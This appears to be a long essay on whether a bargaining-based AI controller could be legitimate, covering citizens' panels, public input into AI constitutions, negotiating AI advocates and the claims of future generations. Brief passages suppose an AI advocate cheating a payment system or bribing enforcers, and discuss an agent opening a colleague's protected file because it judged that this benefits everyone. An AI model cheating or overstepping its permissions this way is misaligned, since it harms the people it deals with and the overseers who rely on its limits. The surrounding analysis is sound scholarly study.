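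Flanigan and colleagues' method computes a lottery over whole panels that makes the lowest chance of selection for any person in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel from that lottery. In the largest pool, this raised the minimum chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. The method was fairer for all ten panels, and substantially fairer for nine. By June 2021, one British organisation had used it to select more than 40 panels.

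Quotas can correct imbalances among people who volunteer, but they can't bring in people who declined the invitation. Suppose 30% of a country distrusts the idea of an AI controller, and 1% of these people accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. The distrustful will make up only about 10% of the pool (0.3 out of 3.1). A panel of 100 could have the right numbers of women, graduates and pensioners and still have about 10 sceptics instead of 30. Organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, if they thought of it and people answered honestly, but they can't set quotas for everything.

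How large should a panel be? Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a problem in statistics. In Qiu's model, a decision-maker learns the preferences of randomly drawn people on randomly drawn issues and then has to choose a set of positions on behalf of the whole population. For yes-or-no issues, the sample reliably shows how much of the population's opinion each possible set of positions matches if the number of answers is at least

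(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and c is a constant. V, the VC dimension, measures how closely the available sets of positions can be tailored to particular answers. Halving the error requires slightly more than four times as many answers. A more flexible range of policies also requires more answers, because otherwise the solver might find a policy that happens to suit the people in the sample but hardly anyone else.

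Qiu's theorem assumes random draws, so it doesn't cover a pool of volunteers. It is also about agreement on average, so a sample could still miss a small minority.

Organisers can influence a citizens' assembly without interfering in the lottery that selects its members. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose proposals the president was supposed to take up "without filter". The prime minister nominated two people from think tanks to chair the committee that set the agenda and procedures. These chairs appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities, while the citizens took turns filling two seats. The committee may have been scrupulous, but if a government bargaining over an AI controller also decides what its citizens' panel discusses, the panel is not an independent check on it.

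A panel also has weak authority to commit other citizens, who did not appoint its members and cannot remove them. The members can say what they think after hearing the evidence, and there is some reason to believe others would think the same. In Ireland, the assemblies made recommendations and the whole electorate then voted in referendums. A controller's designers could similarly have a panel supply the preferences and an elected body or a popular vote approve the result.

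### When developers ask the public

Researchers have already asked the public how an AI should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), staff of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its chatbots. Participants could submit statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 survived moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

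The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. But the researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because their pilot studies had produced poor data without this filter. Around that time, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. The filter is defensible for a chatbot, since people who have never heard of one are unlikely to use it, but a controller that limited everyone's computing hardware would also bind the people the filter excluded.

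*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. That is broadly right, but the scoring rule was stricter than a simple majority. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied together the shares of the two groups that were likely to agree with it, and they kept statements that scored at least 0.723.

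Suppose one group has 650 people, of whom 95% support a statement, and the other has 350, of whom 40% do. About 76% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it fails. The score resembles a Nash product with equal weights. Size gives a group no advantage, and a statement with no support in one group scores zero. This protects only groups that the software detects. Twenty people in the smaller group who all strongly object can reduce that group's support by at most 6 percentage points.

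Huang and colleagues then trained two chatbots that differed only in their constitutions. The chatbot trained on the public's constitution did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge as the one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

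On political questions, however, the answers of the chatbot that followed the public's rules matched the opinions of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. As Pitkin argued, following people's instructions and resembling them are different kinds of representation, and the participants here seem to have asked for the first at the expense of the second.

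These votes lack information that a solver needs to work out a bargain. People said whether they agreed with each principle but not how much of one they would give up for another, and the researchers left such conflicts for the model to resolve. For example, knowing that a country wants both clean rivers and cheap electricity doesn't show which it would choose if it couldn't have both.

It is also unclear how closely a chatbot keeps to what people asked for. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. If Dalrymple's design worked, it would do better on this point, because software would have to prove bounds on each policy's behaviour before the parties voted.

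The developers also kept most of the power. They chose the sample, moderated the statements and set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. The Democracy Levels Framework, which Bachmann and colleagues discuss, ranks arrangements from minimal consultation to substantive collective control, and this experiment is much closer to consultation.

### What participants say about fairness

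A rival experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which later led one of ARIA's six projects, asked people what they thought of the process. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, discussed with an AI chatbot how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot kept asking each participant what they paid attention to in such choices until it could summarise one of their values on a card, which they could edit. About 97% of participants reached the stage of having a card.

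Participants then read short AI-written stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used a method similar to Google's original ranking of web pages to find the values that people considered wisest. The whole process took participants a median of 15 minutes.

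Afterwards the researchers showed participants where their value was in the graph, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of the participants, 89% thought their value's position was fair, and around three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two voting exercises like Huang and colleagues', with comparable samples. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question about how well the process represented people and whether they trusted it.

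These impressive numbers measure acceptance. The study divides legitimacy into "input legitimacy", which depends on whether participants believe the process consulted the right people and counted their views properly, and "output legitimacy", which depends on how good the results seem. Both are largely about what people think, which for Simmons gives nobody a right to rule. The researchers also did not ask participants whether an appropriate group had been consulted, the question that the fishing families, or anyone else left out, would most want to raise.

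The low stakes also matter, because it is easier to accept 499 strangers ranking your value below someone else's than a controller rationing your water. A tougher test would be to let people lose something they care about, then ask them whether the process was fair. Even that would measure only acceptance, though supporters of democracy would have good reason to care about the answer.

The chatbot also considerably influenced what people said. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot steered the conversation towards their own experiences and produced a more personal value. Participants felt equally well represented by their cards whether or not they had started with a slogan, which suggests that most did not feel manipulated. But someone who believes that abortion is murder probably wants the law to forbid it, and this demand would never reach the solver.

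This would not surprise Saward, who holds that representatives always help to shape the interests they claim to represent. The problem for a bargain is that one AI model shaped everyone's interests. It also wrote the stories, and designed them to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to bias in the model.

### AI systems that stand in for people

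An AI might learn enough about someone to state their preferences without asking them each time. *AI and My Values* (2026) tested how people react to this. The researchers used each participant's past chatbot conversations to produce a graph of their values, answers in their voice, and a chart of scores to compare with their own answers to a standard questionnaire. When the AI's assessment differed from the participant's, the researchers asked the participant whether the AI had identified a blind spot or made a mistake.

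Anyone who tests an AI stand-in faces this problem, because the only thing to check it against is what the person says about herself. A delegate would defer to her, while a trustee might tell the solver that she cares more about security than she admits, and could be right. But if the AI may overrule her, she loses one of the few ways to catch its mistakes. An accurate profile could also be used against her, since a party that knew the least she would accept could offer her exactly that. The researchers asked participants how they would feel about showing their graph to employers, friends or family, and could also have asked about an opponent in a negotiation.

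In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) would go further and have an AI simulate the bargain itself. They take the Nash solution as the ideal, but finding out what everyone wants takes a lot of time and effort, so they suggest that the AI should choose among less demanding substitutes according to the stakes. It might follow an established rule in ordinary cases and imagine a negotiation between the people concerned in unusual ones.

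They tested this by prompting four AI models to reason in different ways, first on 130 cases used to develop the prompts and then on 240 about AI agents at work. In one of the 240, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research colleague it can't reach. Following the usual rule was the right answer in half of the 240 cases, while in the rest, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects.

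| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Nearly perfect | Noticeably worse | Very little |
| Find and follow the rules | Nearly perfect | Poor | Little |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Nearly perfect | High | In between |

The models can evidently reason about mutual benefit when told to. But Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided on the right answers themselves, and they designed the hard cases so that an imaginary negotiation would lead to those answers. The study didn't include a real colleague's view on whether she minded about the file. The models also only had to approve or reject an action that would benefit everyone, whereas parties bargaining over a controller would have to divide the benefits.

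Even a perfect simulation would provide only hypothetical consent, though this may be the best anyone can do for people who can't speak for themselves, such as future generations. Levine and colleagues think actual bargaining is especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement, and an AI controller creates such a situation. They also suggest that AI systems could each argue for a different stakeholder, and a committee of people could accept or reject the outcome. This would restore some human authority, but the committee would then need to represent the stakeholders too.

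### Advocates that negotiate

Several people would like to give everyone an AI system that negotiates for them. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing for himself, calls it a personal advocate in his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and his neighbour could settle their differences privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining usually isn't, so governments impose crude rules. Krier thinks AI could make bargaining cheap enough for millions of people to do it at once.

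In one of Krier's examples, an AI system is planning a delivery lorry's route. A family on one street has a child with asthma, so their advocate asks a high price for letting diesel vehicles through. The lorry's system compares this price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, everyone's advocate drops the price at once. In another example, 10,000 people living near a factory could organise almost instantly to demand payment for its pollution. Krier would leave some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to a vote in which everyone counts equally.

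ARIA has taken up a similar idea outside Safeguarded AI. In a programme thesis of 9 February, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives", which would keep adjusting to their preferences and negotiate on their behalf. Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay she wrote in 2026 with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, builds on Krier's proposal. She hopes that cheaper bargaining will allow coalitions of people and AI systems to find Pareto improvements, and to spend some of the gains on defending themselves against attack. (She accepts that those who start with more may also gain more.)

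Ammann distinguishes deliberation, in which a party works out what it wants, from bargaining, in which it deals with others. An advocate needs to do both. Ammann treats a nation's citizens as a single party that must deliberate until it has a coherent position, but, as with the 23 regions voting on their dams, such a position may not exist.

She thinks people would need more than advocates. They would also need reliable shared information, ways to specify complicated deals, and secure hardware and sensors to check that everyone kept to them. Without such checks, a party might agree to limit its computing hardware and then hide some of it. She also wants people to be able to check their advocates' work, because even a well-meaning AI can misunderstand its instructions or be sabotaged.

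In Dalrymple's design, the elicitors and the solver would already do part of an advocate's work. A personal advocate could also argue over the agenda, study the reports on a proposed policy and advise its user how to vote. The moral graph study dismisses bargaining as a way to align powerful AI because the participants would have to exchange too much information about which trade-offs they would accept. This is probably true for people, but AI advocates could exchange far more. The solver would still have to find a policy that satisfied all of them.

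Advocates also have an advantage if legitimacy depends on consent. Governments and citizens' panels speak for millions of people who never individually agreed to this representation, while each person could choose her own advocate and tell it what it may accept. For the first time, everyone in a very large bargain could authorise it individually. But each person would have to understand what she was authorising, and clicking "accept" on an advocate's terms of service is not informed consent to a worldwide limit on computing hardware.

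One reader of Krier's essay commented on the Cosmos Institute's website that rich people might have better advocates, and worried that a sufficiently capable one could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforced the contracts. Krier had argued that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and proposed publicly funded advocates for people who couldn't afford one, on the model of public defenders. The phone comparison is not very reassuring, because a negotiator's value depends on how good the other side's negotiator is, whereas a phone works just as well if your neighbour has a better one.

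Another reader pointed out that some of the effort of negotiating is useful. Taking the trouble to write a letter or attend a meeting shows that you care. AI has already made job applications less informative by letting people send out hundreds of them. If objecting to a policy takes no effort, every advocate may object to everything, and the parties will find it harder to tell who would really suffer.

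Krier expects the right rules to keep advocates honest. Homeowners negotiating with a developer, for example, could each privately state the lowest price they would accept, and all receive a common price if the deal goes through. He says exaggerating would then only risk losing the deal. But suppose three owners would accept 8, 9 and 10 units, and the developer can afford to pay each of them 15. If all three must agree, the common price has to be at least 10. The third owner can claim 14, and everyone gets 14. She risks asking too much, but a good advocate could estimate the developer's limit. Krier's further safeguard, a fee that rises with the price an owner claims, would make bluffing more expensive.

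Krier thinks advocates can price noise or diesel fumes but not the risk that somebody releases an engineered pathogen, and he leaves the prevention of such catastrophes to the state. Preventing them is the main task Dalrymple had in mind for a controller. Krier is surely right that nobody should bargain with the person holding the pathogen. But the rest of the world would still have to agree on how much surveillance to accept to stop that person and who should pay for it, and advocates might help with that.

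In Krier's scheme, an advocate answers to its user but must also obey the law and its provider's terms of service. Competition might help people escape a bad provider, but they can't change their country's laws so easily. A government that persecutes a woman can also make it illegal for her advocate to say so, and the solver would then receive a report of her preferences that omits the most important one.

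## Future generations and others who cannot take part

The fourth premise of the argument for legitimacy is that people who cannot take part in the bargain are adequately protected. Most of these people have not been born yet. A controller that managed rivers or nuclear waste for a few decades could greatly help or harm them, and no advocate could ask them what they want.

People born in 2150 can neither offer cooperation today nor withhold it, whereas a small country outside the coalition can refuse to sell it minerals, or can join a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* calls the imbalance of power between living and future people permanent, while power among people who live at the same time can shift. Future people also cannot authorise a proxy, or dismiss one who serves them badly. The living also partly shape what future people will want. A generation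 that has never seen a wild salmon may not ask for a river with salmon in it, so a controller could satisfy later people's preferences by teaching them to want less.

Some philosophers conclude that future people have no rights against the living. On the "will theory", a right belongs to someone who can demand or waive it, which people not yet born cannot do. The rival "interest theory" requires only that a right protect an interest of its holder. Others argue that people who don't exist cannot have anything, including rights. But future people will have rights once they exist, and the living can act now in ways that violate those rights later. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines leaving a man-trap on his land that maims a five-year-old ten years later. He would be to blame, although the child did not exist when he set the trap.

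### Contracts between generations

Theories that base morality on mutual advantage have the most trouble including future people. In 1986 David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the terms on which self-interested people would rationally agree to cooperate. On this view, the living would seem free to use everything up, since they gain nothing by saving for the distant future.

Gauthier replied that generations overlap. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) gives an example of how overlap could give people a reason to save for later generations. Your nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so she will look after you only if you set that money aside for him. If paying for care would cost you more than £10,000, you do better to save for your nephew, even if you and he are never alive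 at the same time. Joseph Heath formalized the idea and concluded that every generation has a threat against all earlier ones. If people expect cooperation to collapse at some future point, those just before that point have no reason to cooperate, nor do those before them, and so on back to the present.

Arrhenius shows that the threat works only against some kinds of damage. In his example, four people of different ages farm a field together in each 20-year period. The three younger ones cooperate and get 6 units each. The oldest, whom nobody can punish later, shirks and gets 9. If nobody cooperated, each would get 3. Suppose the people in the first period use a fertiliser that raises the return from cooperation by half but makes the soil useless in the fifth period only. Over their lifetimes, the four people who use the fertiliser gain 10 units between them, and the next four to be born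 lose 18. Yet the victims cannot do better by refusing to cooperate. One who refuses in the fourth period ends up with at most 17 units, compared with 22 if she keeps cooperating.

Earlier people can also make refusing more painful. If they empty the river of fish, their grandchildren will have less to live on if cooperation fails. In bargaining terms, this lowers the grandchildren's disagreement point. *A Contract on Future Generations?* similarly criticises attempts to link the generations in a chain, arguing that the generations face a worse collective action problem than the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off.

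Rawls relies on fairness instead of threats. He imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their wealth, their talents or their generation. But he also assumes they are all alive at the same time, so they know they cannot change what earlier generations saved, and could agree to save nothing themselves. In 1971, he first tried to solve this by assuming each of them cares about somebody in the next generation. For example, a grandfather would provide for his granddaughter because his son cares about her.

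In *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, Arrhenius and Andersson review the objections to assuming benevolence. Brian Barry thought the assumption's only justification was that it solved the problem. Jane English noticed that Rawls himself had given reasons against it. Another objection is that the best way to help the worst-off people in the next generation might be to use up resources that the following generation will need. Arrhenius and Andersson add that future people would count only because someone alive happens to care about them, which is a poor way to treat them as equals.

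Rawls later dropped the assumption. In his revised version, people choose the rule for saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Each generation must save until just institutions are secure, and then maintain them.

The designers of a bargaining solver can enter future people as parties and assign them a disagreement point, even though future people cannot threaten anyone. But the living parties need a reason to accept this, and their own advantage will not always provide one. Arrhenius makes a similar complaint about Heath, who ends up using an imaginary bargain between generations to rule out unfair outcomes. If the imaginary bargain is enough to rule them out, the appeal to self-interest is unnecessary. Rawls's later rule at least gives the parties a question they could try to answer, which is what they would have wanted a controller to do if a coalition had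 switched one on in 1950.

### A floor for people who might never have existed

Suppose the founders agree to give future people the same status-quo floor as everybody else. They then face what philosophers call the non-identity problem.

Parfit compares two choices. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills or injures thousands of people. We can assume that the same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so his choice was worse for them. In the second, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will make life slightly better for two centuries, after which it causes a similar catastrophe. But an energy policy affects whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later would be a different child. Parfit thinks that nobody alive after two centuries would have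 been born if the community had chosen a safer policy. The victims therefore owe their existence to the risky policy, and if their lives are worth living, it was not worse for them.

Causes much smaller than an AI controller have changed who was born. A British miners' strike in 1974 made television close down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The European Commission estimates that its Erasmus student exchanges may have led to more than a million babies. A controller that enforced worldwide limits on computing hardware, and so changed what many people did for a living, would probably change who is born faster than either.

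Someone who would not exist in the baseline has no utility there for the solver to compare with her utility under a policy. Consider a policy that uses up groundwater, as in a case of Parfit's about depleting resources:

| | Each person alive now | Each person alive in 2250 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 |
| Depletion | 6 | 2 |

The figures for 2250 are for two different sets of people, and a life at 2 units is still worth living. If the designers assign 0 to someone who never exists, depletion looks like a Pareto improvement, because each living person gains 1 unit and each person in 2250 gains 2. Only lives worse than never existing would fall below the floor.

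The designers could also count the people who would have lived in 2250 under the status quo but whom depletion prevents from being born. Each of them would fall from 5 to 0, so the floor would rule out depletion. But it would also rule out a policy that gave everyone in 2250 an excellent life at 9 units, because that policy also changes who is born. The floor would then block every policy with any real effect. The remaining option is to leave the baseline blank and apply the floor only to people who exist either way, which leaves nearly everyone in 2250 unprotected.

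Dalrymple's 2024 safety specification has the same gap. It limits harm to people who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. It would cover the technician's victims but not those of the risky policy, who would not have existed in that case.

Tremmel (2018), in *Fact-insensitive thought experiments in climate ethics*, thinks philosophers take the problem too seriously. His "insignificant-causal-factors rejoinder" is that so many things influence who is born that no single policy matters much. This doesn't help the solver, because a person's existence can depend on a policy even if it also depends on many other things, and she then still has no utility in the baseline.

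Parfit himself concluded that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. Anyone who agrees should count it as a defect that the floor does not rule out depletion, and look for a better rule.

### A minimum, a group or a trustee

*The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations* (Herstein, 2009) suggests that if future people have a claim, its holders could be future individuals, future groups or types of future people. The main ways to repair the floor follow a similar division.

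One option is to give every individual a fixed minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends an account on which an act can harm someone by leaving her below a set standard, even if she would not otherwise have existed. If the minimum is 4 units, depletion fails the standard because it leaves people in 2250 with 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests defining the standard by basic needs, such as food, since future people may have very different preferences from ours. This would also make it harder for a controller to meet the standard by changing what people want. The minimum that davidad had in mind was a person's previous standard of living. Someone born in 2090 has no previous standard, so the designers would have to choose a level for her.

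A minimum does not protect people who stay above it, wherever the designers set it. Stealing a rich man's new convertible harms him even though he remains very comfortable, and a policy that reduced life in 2250 from 9 units to 4.1 would pass a minimum of 4. The designers could combine the two rules, with a minimum for everyone and a status-quo floor for anyone who would exist in both worlds. But this would protect the living more than their descendants, and a case from Parfit makes that difference look arbitrary. One medical programme would treat pregnant women and prevent a handicap in 1,000 children a year. Another would advise women to wait two months before conceiving, so that 1,000 healthy children were born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the same handicap. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, although cancelling the second would not be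 worse for any particular child.

The minimum is harder to apply in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child would also be enslaved. If everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple seem to do wrong by having any child, which is hard to believe. A controller would face a similar difficulty if every available policy left some future people below the minimum, so its designers would need a rule for choosing the least bad policy.

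A minimum for future people is also met if nobody is born. According to the encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice, rights of this kind may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one. This is a serious gap for a controller whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophes. The living might well fill it, because they don't want humanity to end. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of the things people value now depend on their expecting others to live after them.

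The second repair compares groups rather than individuals. Edward Page (1999), in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change*, imagines the elders of a Pacific island meeting near the end of this century. The sea has covered part of the island, most of the islanders have left, and many of their customs have died out. No islander can say that she would have been better off if earlier generations had cut their emissions, because she would not have existed. But the community would have existed either way, and Page thinks it has interests of its own and that climate change has harmed it.

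Comparing types of people works similarly. The description "whoever lives at the river's mouth in 2100" applies to somebody under every policy, so the solver can compare how well those people do. Parfit objects that this doesn't explain what is wrong with the worse policy, because that policy leaves nobody worse off than she would have been. The comparison also becomes ambiguous if the policies lead to different numbers of people. If one policy leads to a village of 1,000 people with 3 units each and another to a village of 600 people with 4 units each, the second has a higher average but a lower total, 2,400 instead of 3,000. Page offers the group approach only for a limited range of cases, and it fits an island with a long history better than it fits all of humanity, whose survival may depend on the choice of policy.

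The third repair is to give the claim to a trustee, a living person or office that bargains for future people. The trustee can object to a policy, vote in the review and exercise a veto on their behalf. But a trustee cannot work out how well off a person would be in a world where that person never exists, so the trustee would still need a minimum standard, or a comparison between groups, to know when to object.

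### Billions of parties or one

The designers also have to decide how much weight to give future people. Suppose 100 billion people will live after the roughly 8.3 billion alive today. If the gain to be divided is fixed, each party's share is proportional to its weight, so small changes in how the designers count people have large effects on the shares.

| How the designers count | Future people's share | Share of each living person compared with each future person |
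|---|---|---|
| Every person is an equal party | 92% | Equal |
| The living are one party and future people another | 50% | 12 times as much |
| Future people are one party beside 193 states | 0.5% | About 2,300 times as much |

It is hard to imagine living people giving up a 92% share, and just as hard to defend a 0.5% share, which gives 100 billion future people the same weight as Tuvalu. The designers could lower the 92% by discounting future people's interests. At 1% a year, someone who lives 200 years from now counts for about 14% as much as a living person, and someone who lives 500 years from now counts for less than 1%. But Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, Rawls and Parfit all rejected discounting people's interests merely because they live later.

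The figure of 100 billion future people is a guess, and the controller's policy could change the actual number. If one policy leads to 100 billion future people and another to only 10 billion, counting every person equally gives the future 92% of the weight under the first policy and 55% under the second. The solver needs the weights to choose a policy, but those weights depend on its choice. Fixing the future's share in advance, perhaps at a half, would avoid this circularity, though the number would not be derived from a principle.

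These shares matter less for things that the parties don't have to divide. If the controller prevents a pandemic that would have ended humanity, the living and their descendants both benefit in full. The shares matter most where one generation can gain by leaving the next worse off, as when it depletes groundwater. Even then, if each party is guaranteed a floor, a trustee with 0.5% of the weight could veto the depletion, given a suitable standard to apply. The choice of standard and trustee therefore matters more than the choice of weight.

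### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Wales and Hungary have both tried something like a trustee. A Welsh law of 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and recommends changes. The bodies must respond publicly and need a good reason not to follow a recommendation, but the commissioner cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The motorway's cost was also a reason, so it is hard to say how much her opposition contributed.

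Hungary's parliament created a stronger office and elected its first ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints from the public and intervene in court cases about the environment. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, Hungary merged the office into a general ombudsman's office, where a deputy with less independence took over the work.

Hungary's experience suggests that strong trustees may not last. Living people can remove a trustee who defends future people more forcefully than they would like, and future people cannot dismiss one who neglects them. In a bargain over a controller, the parties negotiating with the trustee would also appoint and pay it. They could protect the office for the controller's whole term, but then nobody, including future people, could remove a trustee who used the veto badly.

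Future Design, a movement that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped start in Japan, asks ordinary people to represent future generations. In an experiment that Saijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three chose between two sums of money, one 900 yen larger than the other. If a group took the larger sum, both of the next group's options fell by 900 yen. 28% of the groups chose the smaller, sustainable sum. When the researchers asked one member of each group to speak for later generations, the share rose to 60%.

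Saijo and colleagues also ran the game in Bangladesh, where groups in the capital chose the sustainable option much less often than groups in the countryside. Results from one Japanese laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would behave. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba used the method outside the laboratory. Some residents planned as if they were living there in 2060 and then negotiated with others who planned from the present, and the two groups had noticeably different priorities.

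The 2017 result is encouraging because the speaker could argue but not veto. But the speaker's job was easy, since everyone knew that the next group would want more money. Someone speaking for people in 2150 has to guess what they will need and which risks they would accept. Each group also had only 900 yen at stake, and a government asked to give up a lead in AI for the sake of future generations might be less willing to listen.

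### Letting later people choose again

The timer in Dalrymple's design partly addresses these problems. If the controller stops after some decades, people who were not alive at the beginning can choose again, so the founders never have to settle what those people would want. In 2022 he proposed setting the length by weighing the harm from locking in some decisions for that period against the time researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. He was "pretty confident" that training with a time limit could produce controllers that avoid lock-in.

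The reply works best for decisions that later people can reverse, such as a limit on hardware. There is also a good argument for it, since people can choose again only if they exist. A controller that prevents extinction and then stops leaves later generations nearly all of the important choices.

However, if a term lasted decades, many people would reach adulthood long before they could vote. About 130 million babies are born each year, so nearly 4 billion people would be born during a 30-year term. About 1.6 billion of them, those born in the first 12 years, would be adults by the end. Someone who turned 18 just after the founders voted would be 48 before she had a say. The one-week term that Kolly and Segerie give as an example would avoid this. They also report that Dalrymple hoped to find specifications that would keep people safe for a few weeks while researchers looked for something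 better, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But a controller that had to win a new vote every week could hardly carry out a long-term plan.

The timer stops the controller but cannot reverse everything it has done. In a footnote, davidad mentions an initial period in which the controller would be "building planetary-scale infrastructure". Later generations might be free to choose a new policy but have no practical way to replace that infrastructure.

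The timer also gives the controller no incentive to avoid harm that comes after the end date, because training ignores whatever happens then. If the term ends in 2060 and a cheap storage tank will leak in 2070, the leak doesn't affect the score. The designers could require the controller to leave the world in a certain condition at the end, for example with a given amount of groundwater and no waste in tanks with less than a century of life left. They would have to think of each condition in advance or appoint a trustee to propose them. The timer therefore reduces the need for someone to represent future generations but doesn't remove it.

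### Children, people who cannot state preferences, and animals

Arrhenius finds it "somewhat bizarre" to apply the idea of a contract to children or the unborn, since adults can only be benevolent towards them. But children are much easier to protect than the unborn. A seven-year-old exists in the baseline, so the floor gives her a definite guarantee. She can say some of what she wants, and if the term is short enough, she can reject the arrangement when she grows up. Theorists still disagree about whether she counts as a party. According to Arrhenius and Andersson, Rawls includes children because they have the capacity for moral personality, even if it is undeveloped, while Bruce Ackerman excludes them because they lack the skills for the kind of dialogue that he thinks justifies political principles.

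Some adults with severe dementia or profound intellectual disabilities cannot state preferences about a policy and may never be able to. The floor covers them too, but somebody else must estimate their utilities, and they will not be able to correct the estimate in a later vote. A guardian who knows someone well can often tell what frightens or pleases her. But guardians can also have interests of their own, for instance if a policy would cut the cost of care, so someone else would need to check their reports as part of the review.

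Animals raise nearly all of these difficulties. They cannot authorise anyone to represent them, and any weight the designers give them will look arbitrary. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times the number of people alive, so equal weight per head would leave humans with a small share of the bargain. Page notes that the non-identity problem also applies to animals. It arises sooner for them than for humans, because most farmed chickens live for only a few weeks. Within a few months of the controller's launch, nearly all living chickens would be ones that might never have hatched without it, so a status-quo floor would not protect them. A minimum standard, such as enough space to turn around and spread their wings, would still apply.

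## Whether the status-quo floor entrenches existing distributions

A status-quo floor protects what everyone already has, even if they have far more than their neighbours or inherited what their grandparents stole. The fifth premise of the argument for legitimacy is that this is a fair starting point. Whether the floor entrenches the existing distribution depends largely on what "no worse off" is compared with and on how much new wealth there is to share.

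### Worse off than what?

When two parties divide a fixed total, T, and value every unit equally, the Nash solution gives the first party

(T + d₁ − d₂) / 2

where d₁ and d₂ are the parties' utilities at the disagreement point. For the second party, swap d₁ and d₂. Raising both by one unit changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters, and the parties end up exactly as far apart as they were at the disagreement point.

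The table uses six possible baselines as disagreement points for dividing the familiar 10 units, with some invented details.

| Baseline | Assumption | Disagreement point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | None | 4 and 1 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| The future without superintelligence | The second party is about to lose its only unit | 4 and 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Previous standard of living | The first party lives on 2 of its 4 units and saves the rest | 2 and 1 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
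| Respect for boundaries | The first party gains a unit by dumping waste, which costs the second party a unit | 3 and 2 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| A fair initial position | Fairness means equal shares of the present 5 units | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 |
| An unrestricted random dictator | Whoever wins the draw takes all 10 units | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Dalrymple's baseline is a forecast of how people would fare in a world without superintelligence, which can differ a good deal from what they have today. Shares in AI companies are valuable partly because investors expect very powerful AI. A floor at present holdings would guarantee shareholders that value, while a floor at the forecast would guarantee them much less. But the forecast also lowers the floor for anyone whose situation is expected to get worse. A low-lying country that will lose farmland to the sea because of other countries' emissions has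 poor prospects without a deal, so it gets less from the bargain even if nobody threatens it.

In 2022, davidad mentioned a minimum of enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. This protects what people live on rather than what they own. The two are nearly the same for most people, but a billionaire owns far more than they live on. davidad gave this minimum only as an example, so he may not have had the difference in mind.

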